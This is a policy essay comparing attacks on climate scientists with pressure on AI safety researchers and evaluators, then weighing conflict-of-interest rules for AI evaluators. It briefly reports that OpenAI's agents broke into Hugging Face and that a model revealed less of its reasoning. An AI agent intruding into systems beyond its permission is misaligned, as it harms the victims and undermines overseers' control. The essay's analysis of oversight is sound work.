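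The Wall Street Journal printed the accusation against Santer in full but only part of the response to it. It left out the names of the forty scientists who had signed Santer's reply with him. The American Meteorological Society and UCAR complained in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996) that the newspaper had also cut more than half of a letter from the IPCC's leaders, including their explanation of the review process.

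The campaign failed to stop the change in American policy. On 17 July 1996 the United States announced in Geneva that it would support a binding target, and its representative quoted the report at length. According to Climate Files, an archive of industry documents, the coalition then cited this change when it asked for a new version of Santer's chapter. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, called the allegations completely unjustified.

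Santer kept his job and went on publishing, but he spent most of that summer answering charges instead of doing research. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman, wrote to the Department of Energy, Santer's employer, to ask who had funded him and who had authorised his work on the report. The inquiry found no misconduct. *Perspectives of Scientists Who Become Targets*, a profile by the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, reports that someone left a dead rat on Santer's doorstep and that he has forwarded some of the threatening emails he receives to the FBI.

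### Robert Watson and the ExxonMobil memo

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist and chief scientist of the World Bank, had led the IPCC since 1996 and spoke openly about the dangers of burning fossil fuels. In February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol sent the White House a memo. He asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?", according to Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*. He also accused Watson of using leaked drafts to promote a "personal agenda".

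Randol also asked in the memo whether several American officials, including Michael MacCracken, had "been removed from their positions of influence". MacCracken was one of the forty scientists who had signed Santer's reply.

When Watson's term ended in 2002, the Bush administration declined to renominate him and supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Brown (2002) reported in the Guardian that it was the first contested election for the post. Governments voted on 19 April, and Watson lost 76 to 49, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002).

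The memo proves that an oil company asked for Watson's removal, but not that the company caused it. The White House told The New York Times that Randol's letter had no bearing on its decisions. CBS News carried another explanation for the American vote, that developing countries had for the first time put forward a very strong candidate and deserved a chance. That may explain many of the other 75 votes for Pachauri. But NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* says the decision came immediately after private talks with oil, car and electricity lobbyists. NRDC is an environmental group that campaigned against the administration's climate policy, but it also obtained the memo.

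If the aim was a more accommodating IPCC, Pachauri was a strange choice. Lewis noted at the time that Pachauri took a strong line on emissions and supported the Kyoto Protocol. In its next report, published under Pachauri in 2007, the IPCC expressed more confidence that humans were responsible for warming than it had under Watson in 2001.

An expert can be removed at the end of a term without an accusation or inquiry. A government can always say it prefers another candidate, and often this is true. Losing the post did not end Watson's career, and he later chaired the international panel on biodiversity. A scientist with less standing might be more careful not to offend the governments that decide her next appointment.

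### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit helps maintain one of the main records of global temperature. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data, keeping opponents out of journals and hiding information. Mohammad Al-Sabban, Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator, told the BBC that the emails suggested there was no link between human activity and climate change.

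In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which after about 1960 stopped following the warming that thermometers recorded. For a graph on the cover of a report, Jones had replaced the later tree-ring estimates with thermometer readings, and a reader of the graph could not have known about the replacement.

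In 2010, a House of Commons committee and two panels set up by the university investigated, and none found that scientists had fabricated results. The fullest inquiry, led by Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, said the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt but called the 1999 graph misleading. To test the accusation of manipulation, Russell's team downloaded public temperature data, wrote its own program and produced a similar warming trend in about two days.

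The critics' complaints about secrecy were better founded. For years they had used freedom of information law to ask for the unit's data and correspondence, and in July 2009 dozens of similar requests arrived within a few days. Jones had earlier asked a colleague to delete emails about the IPCC's 2007 report. Russell found a consistent failure to be properly open, and the official who enforces the law said the university had not handled requests properly, but the deadline for prosecution had passed.

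Organised requests like these can take up much of a small research group's time, and scientists write less frankly if they expect opponents to read their emails. But a public body that produces evidence for expensive policies should expect requests for its data. Critics can use the data to repeat the work, whereas private letters are mainly useful for attacking the person who did it. The unit would have been in a stronger position if it had published its data early and fought only to keep its letters private.

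Some critics rejected the inquiries because the university had commissioned two of them and Lord Oxburgh, who led one, chaired a wind energy company. The IPCC, which had itself been criticized for an error about Himalayan glaciers, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the following year. Jones stepped aside during the investigations and returned in July 2010 to a new post as director of research. He said he had received death threats and had thought about suicide. Police closed the case in 2012 without identifying the thieves.

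### American climate assessment since 2025

The second Trump administration has mostly removed climate scientists in groups, without accusing them of misconduct. In February 2025, Reuters reported that the administration had kept American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in China, including Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the IPCC working group on limiting climate change. In March, NASA closed her office and dismissed its staff.

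In April the administration cancelled the main contract supporting the National Climate Assessment, a report that a 1990 law requires every four years. Later that month it dismissed all of the nearly 400 volunteers writing the next edition. It told them in an email, quoted by the Associated Press and other news organisations, that the government was re-evaluating the report's scope. That summer the official website for earlier editions went offline.

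The Department of Energy then published its own review of climate science in July 2025, written by five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. All five had scientific or economic credentials but were known for doubting mainstream conclusions about how serious climate change is. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on government advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings.

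In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which he called a major source of "climate alarmism". UCAR, the university consortium that had defended Santer in 1996, runs the centre. A month later the government announced that it was withdrawing from the IPCC.

A new government is entitled to choose its advisers, and the dismissed authors had no right to their places. But Santer's opponents had to make a case against him, which he could answer, while the 400 authors were dismissed without any charge. Their findings were also less protected than his because the assessment did not yet exist. The American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union invited scientists to publish the work in journals instead. This preserved some of the research, but journal papers don't have the official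 standing of a report to Congress.

### Disputed departures from Google and OpenAI

The best-known early case in AI is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team and had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices they pick up from training data and their ability to produce convincing falsehoods. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

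Gebru said she would do so if Google met conditions that included telling her who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also wrote to an internal group criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant studies and that the authors had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks.

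Google's objection, like the one to Santer's chapter, was partly about procedure, but some of its researchers said the company did not usually enforce the two-week rule. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The paper appeared in 2021 and drew far more readers than it would have without the dispute. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

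OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 is more directly relevant to outside assessors. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped organise a call by AI company employees to slow development of the most advanced systems.

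*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team later called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, of the leak. METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

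| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

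OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

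The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and any company would worry about employees discussing its work in disappearing messages. But the researchers say they got no written explanation, and Korbak was dismissed over contact with an organisation OpenAI had assigned him to deal with. OpenAI could give its evidence to an independent reviewer without publishing it. Three inquiries examined the East Anglia scientists' conduct, while the only known inquiry in this case is OpenAI's own.

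The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI announced that staff from METR and Redwood had tested its safeguards. But evaluators also need employees to answer questions candidly and point them to the right records. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He wants companies to write clear rules on what staff may tell auditors, which would help whichever account is true.

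OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both of whom had worked on safety, as Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI sued in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

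### Subpoenas and calls to employers

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional company, legally ordering them to hand over evidence about their funding and communications. It was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed the plan, and suspected him of supporting the nonprofits. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill.

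According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed more of its critics than previously reported, including the San Francisco Foundation, and had failed to find links to Musk. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the subpoenas an attempt to bully critics into silence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended them, saying it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode because it had intervened in the court case on Musk's side. His reason explains the questions about funding better than the request for messages about a state bill.

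A subpoena can harm a small nonprofit that has nothing to hide, because it must pay lawyers and search its files. The head of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also received one, said insurers had become unwilling to insure the group. Most of the subpoenaed groups campaign about AI companies and don't test their models, so the subpoenas were not a direct attack on evaluators. But an evaluator who depends on a few donors could struggle to pay similar legal bills.

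A company can also complain to a critic's employer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that several people at think tanks had told him the chip maker Nvidia contacted their bosses when it disliked the implications of their work. His sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the claim or hear Nvidia's side of a particular case. By contrast, historians can read Rohrabacher's letter about Santer, which worked in much the same way.

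### Removals from public AI bodies

Watson lost his post when he came up for reappointment, and members of the UN AI Panel could lose theirs the same way in 2029, when their first terms end. Staff at national institutes are at risk sooner, because a government can cut their jobs at any time. In February 2025 Axios reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recently hired employees, who had little job protection. Its AI safety institute had many such employees because it was barely a year old.

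In October 2025, the administration also sent layoff notices to hundreds of people at the Commerce Department, which oversees the institute, though a judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. The cuts were broad, so they are weak evidence that anyone was punished for a finding about AI. Elizabeth Kelly's departure as the institute's director is similarly ambiguous. Even untargeted cuts can make the remaining staff more wary of causing trouble, and can remove the people who know how to run a particular test.

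### Where the comparison with climate fails

Fossil fuel companies and their lobbyists mostly denied or played down the risk that climate scientists described, and the Global Climate Coalition wanted to discredit Santer's findings. Several AI companies, by contrast, say publicly that their own products are risky, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations of the three researchers it had just fired. AI companies have more reason to fight over a specific incident, a trade secret or a comparison with a rival than over the general claim that AI could be dangerous.

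Climate scientists are themselves accused of exaggerating for gain, but in AI the accusation is often made against a company. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it. An independent expert who reaches a similar conclusion about the danger may be treated as the company's ally, whatever her actual ties.

A larger difference is who employs the experts. Santer worked for a government laboratory and Jones for a university, so no oil company could dismiss them. Their opponents had to persuade a newspaper, a congressman or a negotiating delegation, which left a public record. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. A company can end their access in one meeting and cite confidentiality when journalists ask why. Pressure on AI experts is therefore easier to apply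 than it was in Santer's case and harder for outsiders to detect.

Companies have a stronger claim to discipline employees than to discipline outsiders, because employees agree to keep secrets and a leak can help a competitor. A dismissal over confidential information is therefore not automatically an attack on science. But a company that dismisses someone for a bad reason can give the same explanation as one with an innocent reason.

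Climate scientists also have a longer record of successful prediction, and Santer's accusers became less believable as the planet warmed. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Fourteen matched the observed warming after the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels and other influences.

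Experts who warn of an AI catastrophe cannot yet be vindicated in this way. Calling their forecasts speculative may be an honest scientific objection, and AI experts should expect more such objections than climate scientists get today. Narrower claims are easier to check. For example, METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack concerned past events that had left records, so a serious critic could ask to see the evidence instead of questioning the investigators' motives.

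### Effects on what scientists publish

The best evidence that political attacks change research comes from medicine. In 2003 a conservative group gave Congress a list of researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health whose work on subjects such as HIV, sex and drug use the group considered wasteful. The agency defended the work. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the researchers for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Around a tenth said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work.

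Kempner relied on researchers' reports about themselves, and those most affected may have been the most willing to answer. She also measured choices of words and topics, and did not find that anyone had falsified a result. As with industry funding, readers could not notice the questions researchers had dropped.

In climate science, the attacks did not stop the IPCC from strengthening its main conclusion. In 1995 it found a "discernible" human influence on climate. It judged human responsibility for most of the recent warming "likely" in 2001 and "very likely" in 2007, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Attacks may still have made individual scientists more guarded, as Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues suggested, or delayed their work, as they did Santer's in 1996. These effects are hard to measure because there is no comparison group of climate scientists who were never accused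 of alarmism.

For AI, the only evidence is statements by people with a stake in the matter. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy and left in 2024, wrote that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. In an earlier Fortune report (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. These accounts agree with each other and with Korbak's. None identifies a finding that OpenAI suppressed, and a researcher who still works there would take a risk by naming one.

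## Rules that protect independence

Institutions try to protect expert judgement with several kinds of rules. Some require experts to disclose their ties, withdraw from certain decisions or stay off a panel. Others prevent the assessed company from controlling experts' pay, make experts harder to remove, or let them publish a dissent. Most existing rules deal with money and jobs, which are easy to list on a form. They do much less about AI evaluators' reliance on developers for access to unreleased models, which evaluators cannot buy or get elsewhere.

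### Six conflict-of-interest regimes

The table compares three established international bodies with three sets of rules for AI.

| Regime | Who sees an expert's declaration | What happens if there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Anyone, through a searchable database | The agency limits the expert's role or bars her, depending on the tie |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Other participants before a meeting, and readers of the report | WHO lets her take part, limits her role or leaves her out |
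| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The IPCC resolves the conflict or does without her, with rare exceptions |
| METR | Readers learn of conflicts that METR could not remove | METR reduces the conflict where possible |
| AEF-1 | Readers of each evaluation | The evaluator applies its own published policy |
| UN AI Panel | Nobody outside the UN, so far | The Panel has published no rule |

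Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to be as open as the EMA. Public declarations let an outsider find a tie that the expert's own institution missed or ignored. They also take away some of the expert's privacy and give hostile critics a list of targets. The IPCC's confidential system avoids both problems, but readers must trust a committee whose reasoning they never see.

WHO lost some of this trust in June 2010, when the BMJ reported that three scientists who had helped write its 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. WHO had collected declarations of interest but had not published them with the guidance. The advice may have been sound, but many people assumed it was wrong because governments had spent heavily on these drugs during a flu pandemic.

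The lack of a conflict-of-interest policy can hurt an expert who has done nothing wrong. Newspapers accused the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from advice he gave to banks and energy companies. The accounting firm KPMG found that the fees had gone to his research institute. But the IPCC had no procedure for deciding whether such work was acceptable, so it could not say that he had followed one. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy in its 2010 review, and the IPCC adopted one in 2011.

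That policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. An author who has argued for years that sea levels will rise quickly does not have a conflict for that reason alone, and the IPCC deals with opinions by balancing its teams of authors. The same distinction makes sense for AI, since a panel that excluded everyone with a firm view on catastrophic risk would lose most of the people who have studied it. However, declaration forms will then not show whether a panel as a whole leans one way.

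### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is popular because it takes little effort and doesn't require any expert to step aside. Relying on it means assuming that readers will discount the claims of an expert with a conflict of interest by roughly the right amount. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In one experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Before guessing, each of these estimators received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had been able to examine the jar closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In half of the pairs where the adviser earned more for high guesses, the estimator learned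 how the adviser was paid.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02. But this extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so their guesses rose further. Estimators earned the least when they knew about the conflict.

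Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects her advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that she no longer owes the other person an honest answer because he has had fair warning.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found another problem with disclosure in experiments published in 2013. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when the information came from a third party, or when people could decide in private. A minister reading a report alone is under less of this pressure than an official meeting the evaluator in person.

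Disclosure worked better in other studies. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could also punish a misleading adviser. In a study by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. A published disclosure policy may therefore have much of its effect before any report exists, because an evaluator may turn down a donation that would be embarrassing to list.

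These findings suggest that the jar experiment overstates the danger for AI evaluators. Its advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to lose, while METR and Apollo Research will want people to believe their next report. But readers of a report on an unreleased model are in one respect worse off than the estimators, because they have not seen the model, while the estimators had at least seen the jar.

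Readers who distrust company-funded research may discount rigorous studies along with weak ones. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the quality and the funder. Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. Company funding made them less willing to prescribe even when the trial was rigorous. An AI evaluator who discloses a small tie could similarly lose credibility that her work deserves, which gives her a reason to define narrowly what counts as a tie.

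### Recusal, exclusion and the supply of experts

An expert who recuses herself cannot vote on matters involving her former employer or draft the passage about it, but she may still influence colleagues in conversation. Recusal also works only for individual ties. If a single donor supplies a third of an evaluation organization's income, everyone on the staff has an interest in keeping that donor, so no colleague is free of the conflict and able to step in.

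David Michaels, whom the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) quoted in its case for a strict EU panel, thinks such half measures fail and that institutions must eliminate conflicts of interest. In its letter, the ICCL said the Commission would easily find candidates, but it also quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief competition lawyer, who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If he was right, a panel that admits only people without ties will be small, or its members will know less about the largest models.

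American drug regulation provides some evidence on how excluding experts with conflicts of interest would affect decisions. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration. At 73 per cent of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict, but only about 1 per cent of participants withdrew. Excluding the votes of participants with conflicts would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

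Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied how different ties related to the votes of about 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the drug's maker had about a 63 per cent chance of voting for the drug, compared with 52 per cent for members with no ties. The chance was 84 per cent for those who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such tendency. She could not show that the ties caused the votes, since a company may recruit doctors who already like its drug.

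Her results support exclusion more strongly for some ties than for others. On AI, an expert who advises only OpenAI should probably have no vote on a finding about OpenAI, while one who has done small jobs for five competing developers may be safe enough to let vote if those jobs are disclosed. Those relationships could still make the expert too lenient toward the industry as a whole, and votes on a single company's drug are a poor test for that kind of bias.

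The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy has an exception for scarce expertise. In rare cases, the IPCC can keep an expert with an unresolved conflict if her contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable and publicly disclosed. This handles the shortage of experts better than tolerating ties in general, because the institution has to explain why it needs that particular person. It could also hear from conflicted experts as witnesses without giving them a vote.

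*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* objects to exclusion for a different reason. The essay responds to an open letter in which more than 150 philosophers ask journals to require disclosure of ties to AI companies. Its author supports the request but fears that a ban on industry-funded work will follow, and that other funders and academic fashion also distort research. Philosophers can publish criticism of AI more easily than praise, so their careers also depend on reaching a particular kind of conclusion.

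This is a good reason to extend disclosure to charities and governments, but it does not make all interests equivalent. Career incentives affect almost everyone in a discipline, so readers can allow for them without a disclosure form. Only a few people have a contract with the company being assessed, and readers cannot identify them unless they disclose it. The essay also notes that companies may fund sincere people whose work happens to suit them. Excluding those people from a panel would not solve this problem, because the panel would still read the literature that includes their funded articles.

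### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The AI Evaluator Forum published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the standard comes from organisations that have to meet it. Evaluators fill in a checklist and publish the answers with their findings.

Three of its clauses deal with conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, the company whose model is being tested, have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires clear disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, with specific questions about matters such as shares and current jobs.

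When Bak-Coleman published his first article on evaluators' funding, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December 2026 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He called the standard "Swiss cheese" and complained that its 39 references include almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest. He also contrasted its 19 pages with the single page that medical journal editors need. That comparison is unfair, because AEF-1 covers the operating conditions of an evaluation in general and the clauses he quotes take up about two pages, but his specific objections are more serious.

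**Recent jobs and pending offers.** AEF-1 asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while carrying out the evaluation. Someone who left such a job last month or will start one next month can answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that other policies cover past interests too. The journal PNAS, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

He gives three examples. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety document for the GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report on tests of GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not list his old job.

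The job talks are the most troubling case, because the evaluator stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill while assessing the company. But Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR told readers about a conflict that the specific question had missed, as the general duty in section 2.4 arguably required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have answered the checklist truthfully without disclosing the talks. American law is stricter with federal officials, who generally may not work on a matter that affects a company while they are negotiating a job with it.

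Cunningham's move was public, since he mentions it on his website and METR lists him among its staff, but a reader of the risk report would have had to look it up. Hewitt's case is different because he had contributed to OpenAI's account of the model's risks and might be reluctant to criticise it. Transluce's policy would not have required him to recuse himself automatically for past consulting, and Transluce judges such conflicts itself.

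**Competitors' stakes.** Section 2.2 bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar that company's rivals from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but the evaluator could still carry out the assessment.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, confirms that Goodfire is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that he does not know whether Anthropic still holds its shares.

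A small investor may have little say in a company, so this looks more like a case for disclosure than for exclusion. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict, because Anthropic might like a harsh report on OpenAI, while Goodfire might want OpenAI to hire it again. American heart associations have a rule that would fit this case. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

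**Family and friends.** AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse or dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate it. No specific question on the checklist would cover this case.

Siblings and parents would be easy to add, but friends and former colleagues are harder because the field is so small that almost everyone would have to list someone. In their letter, the philosophers ask authors to disclose close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, which *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* considers too broad. A rule limited to relatives, household members and recent supervisors would catch most serious cases without producing lists that nobody reads.

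**Future access.** An evaluator may soften a finding because she wants the company to invite her back. Bak-Coleman writes in a heading that AEF-1 "cannot" address this. No declaration form could, because every evaluator of closed models has the same interest and readers already know it. Instead, the company has to give up some of its discretion over access, for example by agreeing in advance to several evaluations over two or three years.

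**Donors' holdings.** AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. For example, it lets METR publish a report on Anthropic without telling readers that an early investor in Anthropic has supported METR. Evaluators could close this gap by asking large donors once a year about their main holdings and publishing the answers. They could not expect the same from someone who gives $50, and they might be unable to reach people who give through a pooled fund.

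The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, published eleven weeks before this criticism, already goes further than AEF-1 on two of these points. Its condition on ownership and governance, on a natural reading, also covers competitors of the company being assessed, and the Forum asks for protection from retaliation. The Forum also acknowledges in the letter that far more work is needed. It could add most of the missing questions in a page.

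AEF-1 has been useful despite these gaps. Bak-Coleman could write his article because evaluators had answered published questions. The UN AI Panel has no comparable checklist.

### Who pays and who chooses

If a company does not pay its assessor directly, it cannot reward a favourable report with another contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this principle, saying that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This test favours large firms. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would hardly notice losing the fee, while a ten-person nonprofit might need the same contract to survive. But a firm that can afford to lose one fee may still want to protect a larger business relationship.

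Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for pooled funding. Companies would pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

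The charge would probably raise enough money. Four companies would provide between $40 million and $200 million a year, compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because some developers rent much of their computing power from other companies that build the data centres. A charge based on computing costs would be harder to avoid.

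Control of the fund is a greater difficulty. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, to start the fund and supply its first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessor can stop paying, and the fund's managers will know this. If companies also help decide which methods count, they can exclude an evaluator whose methods produce unwelcome results. A legal duty to pay would deal with the first problem, and a board without industry members would reduce the second.

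The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows that such an arrangement can work. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget for research on air pollution. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned a new analysis of the data, which confirmed the main findings in 2000. Its two funders wanted different answers, so neither could easily steer it. A fund supplied only by AI companies would lack that balance, so governments or charities would need to pay a large share.

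Pooled funding still leaves open who chooses the experts. In Gujarat, the economists also assigned auditors at random. Random assignment would suit AI less well, because an expert on biological weapons cannot replace one on deceptive behaviour. But an outside body could still draw from a list of qualified teams in each field. A company could object in writing to a team on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.

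Companies have strong reasons to resist rules that protect independence. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain bonds, after agencies paid by the issuers had given top ratings to bonds that later collapsed. The final law only required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system. Congress had gone further with auditors after the Enron scandal. Since 2002 a committee of a listed company's board of directors, instead of its managers, has chosen the auditor, though the company still pays. A regulator funded by compulsory fees inspects the auditors' work.

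SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier AI, would have required the developer of a very large model to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer would normally have chosen and paid the auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. A developer can meet the second requirement by reporting that none were involved. The public can therefore learn whether a company uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't regulate who selects or funds them.

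An audit requirement like the one in SB 1047 would help evaluators by preventing companies from refusing all of them. But it would also create a market that favors the cheapest and most agreeable auditors, as in Gujarat before the experiment. Legislators who want informative audits have to set rules for how auditors are chosen as well as how often audits happen.

### Secure posts and the right to disagree

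The rules above would not have helped Robert Watson, who lost the IPCC chair although no one had accused him of a conflict of interest. Rules on tenure address that kind of pressure. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, so he has no reappointment to seek, and the president cannot dismiss him at will. The directors of the British and American AI institutes have no comparable protection.

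A single long term also has a drawback in AI, since an expert appointed in 2026 may know little about the systems of 2036. Non-renewable terms of five or six years would be a reasonable compromise for a panel or an institute. They would not protect its budget, so a government that cannot remove a director could still leave her with no staff by cutting the institute's funding.

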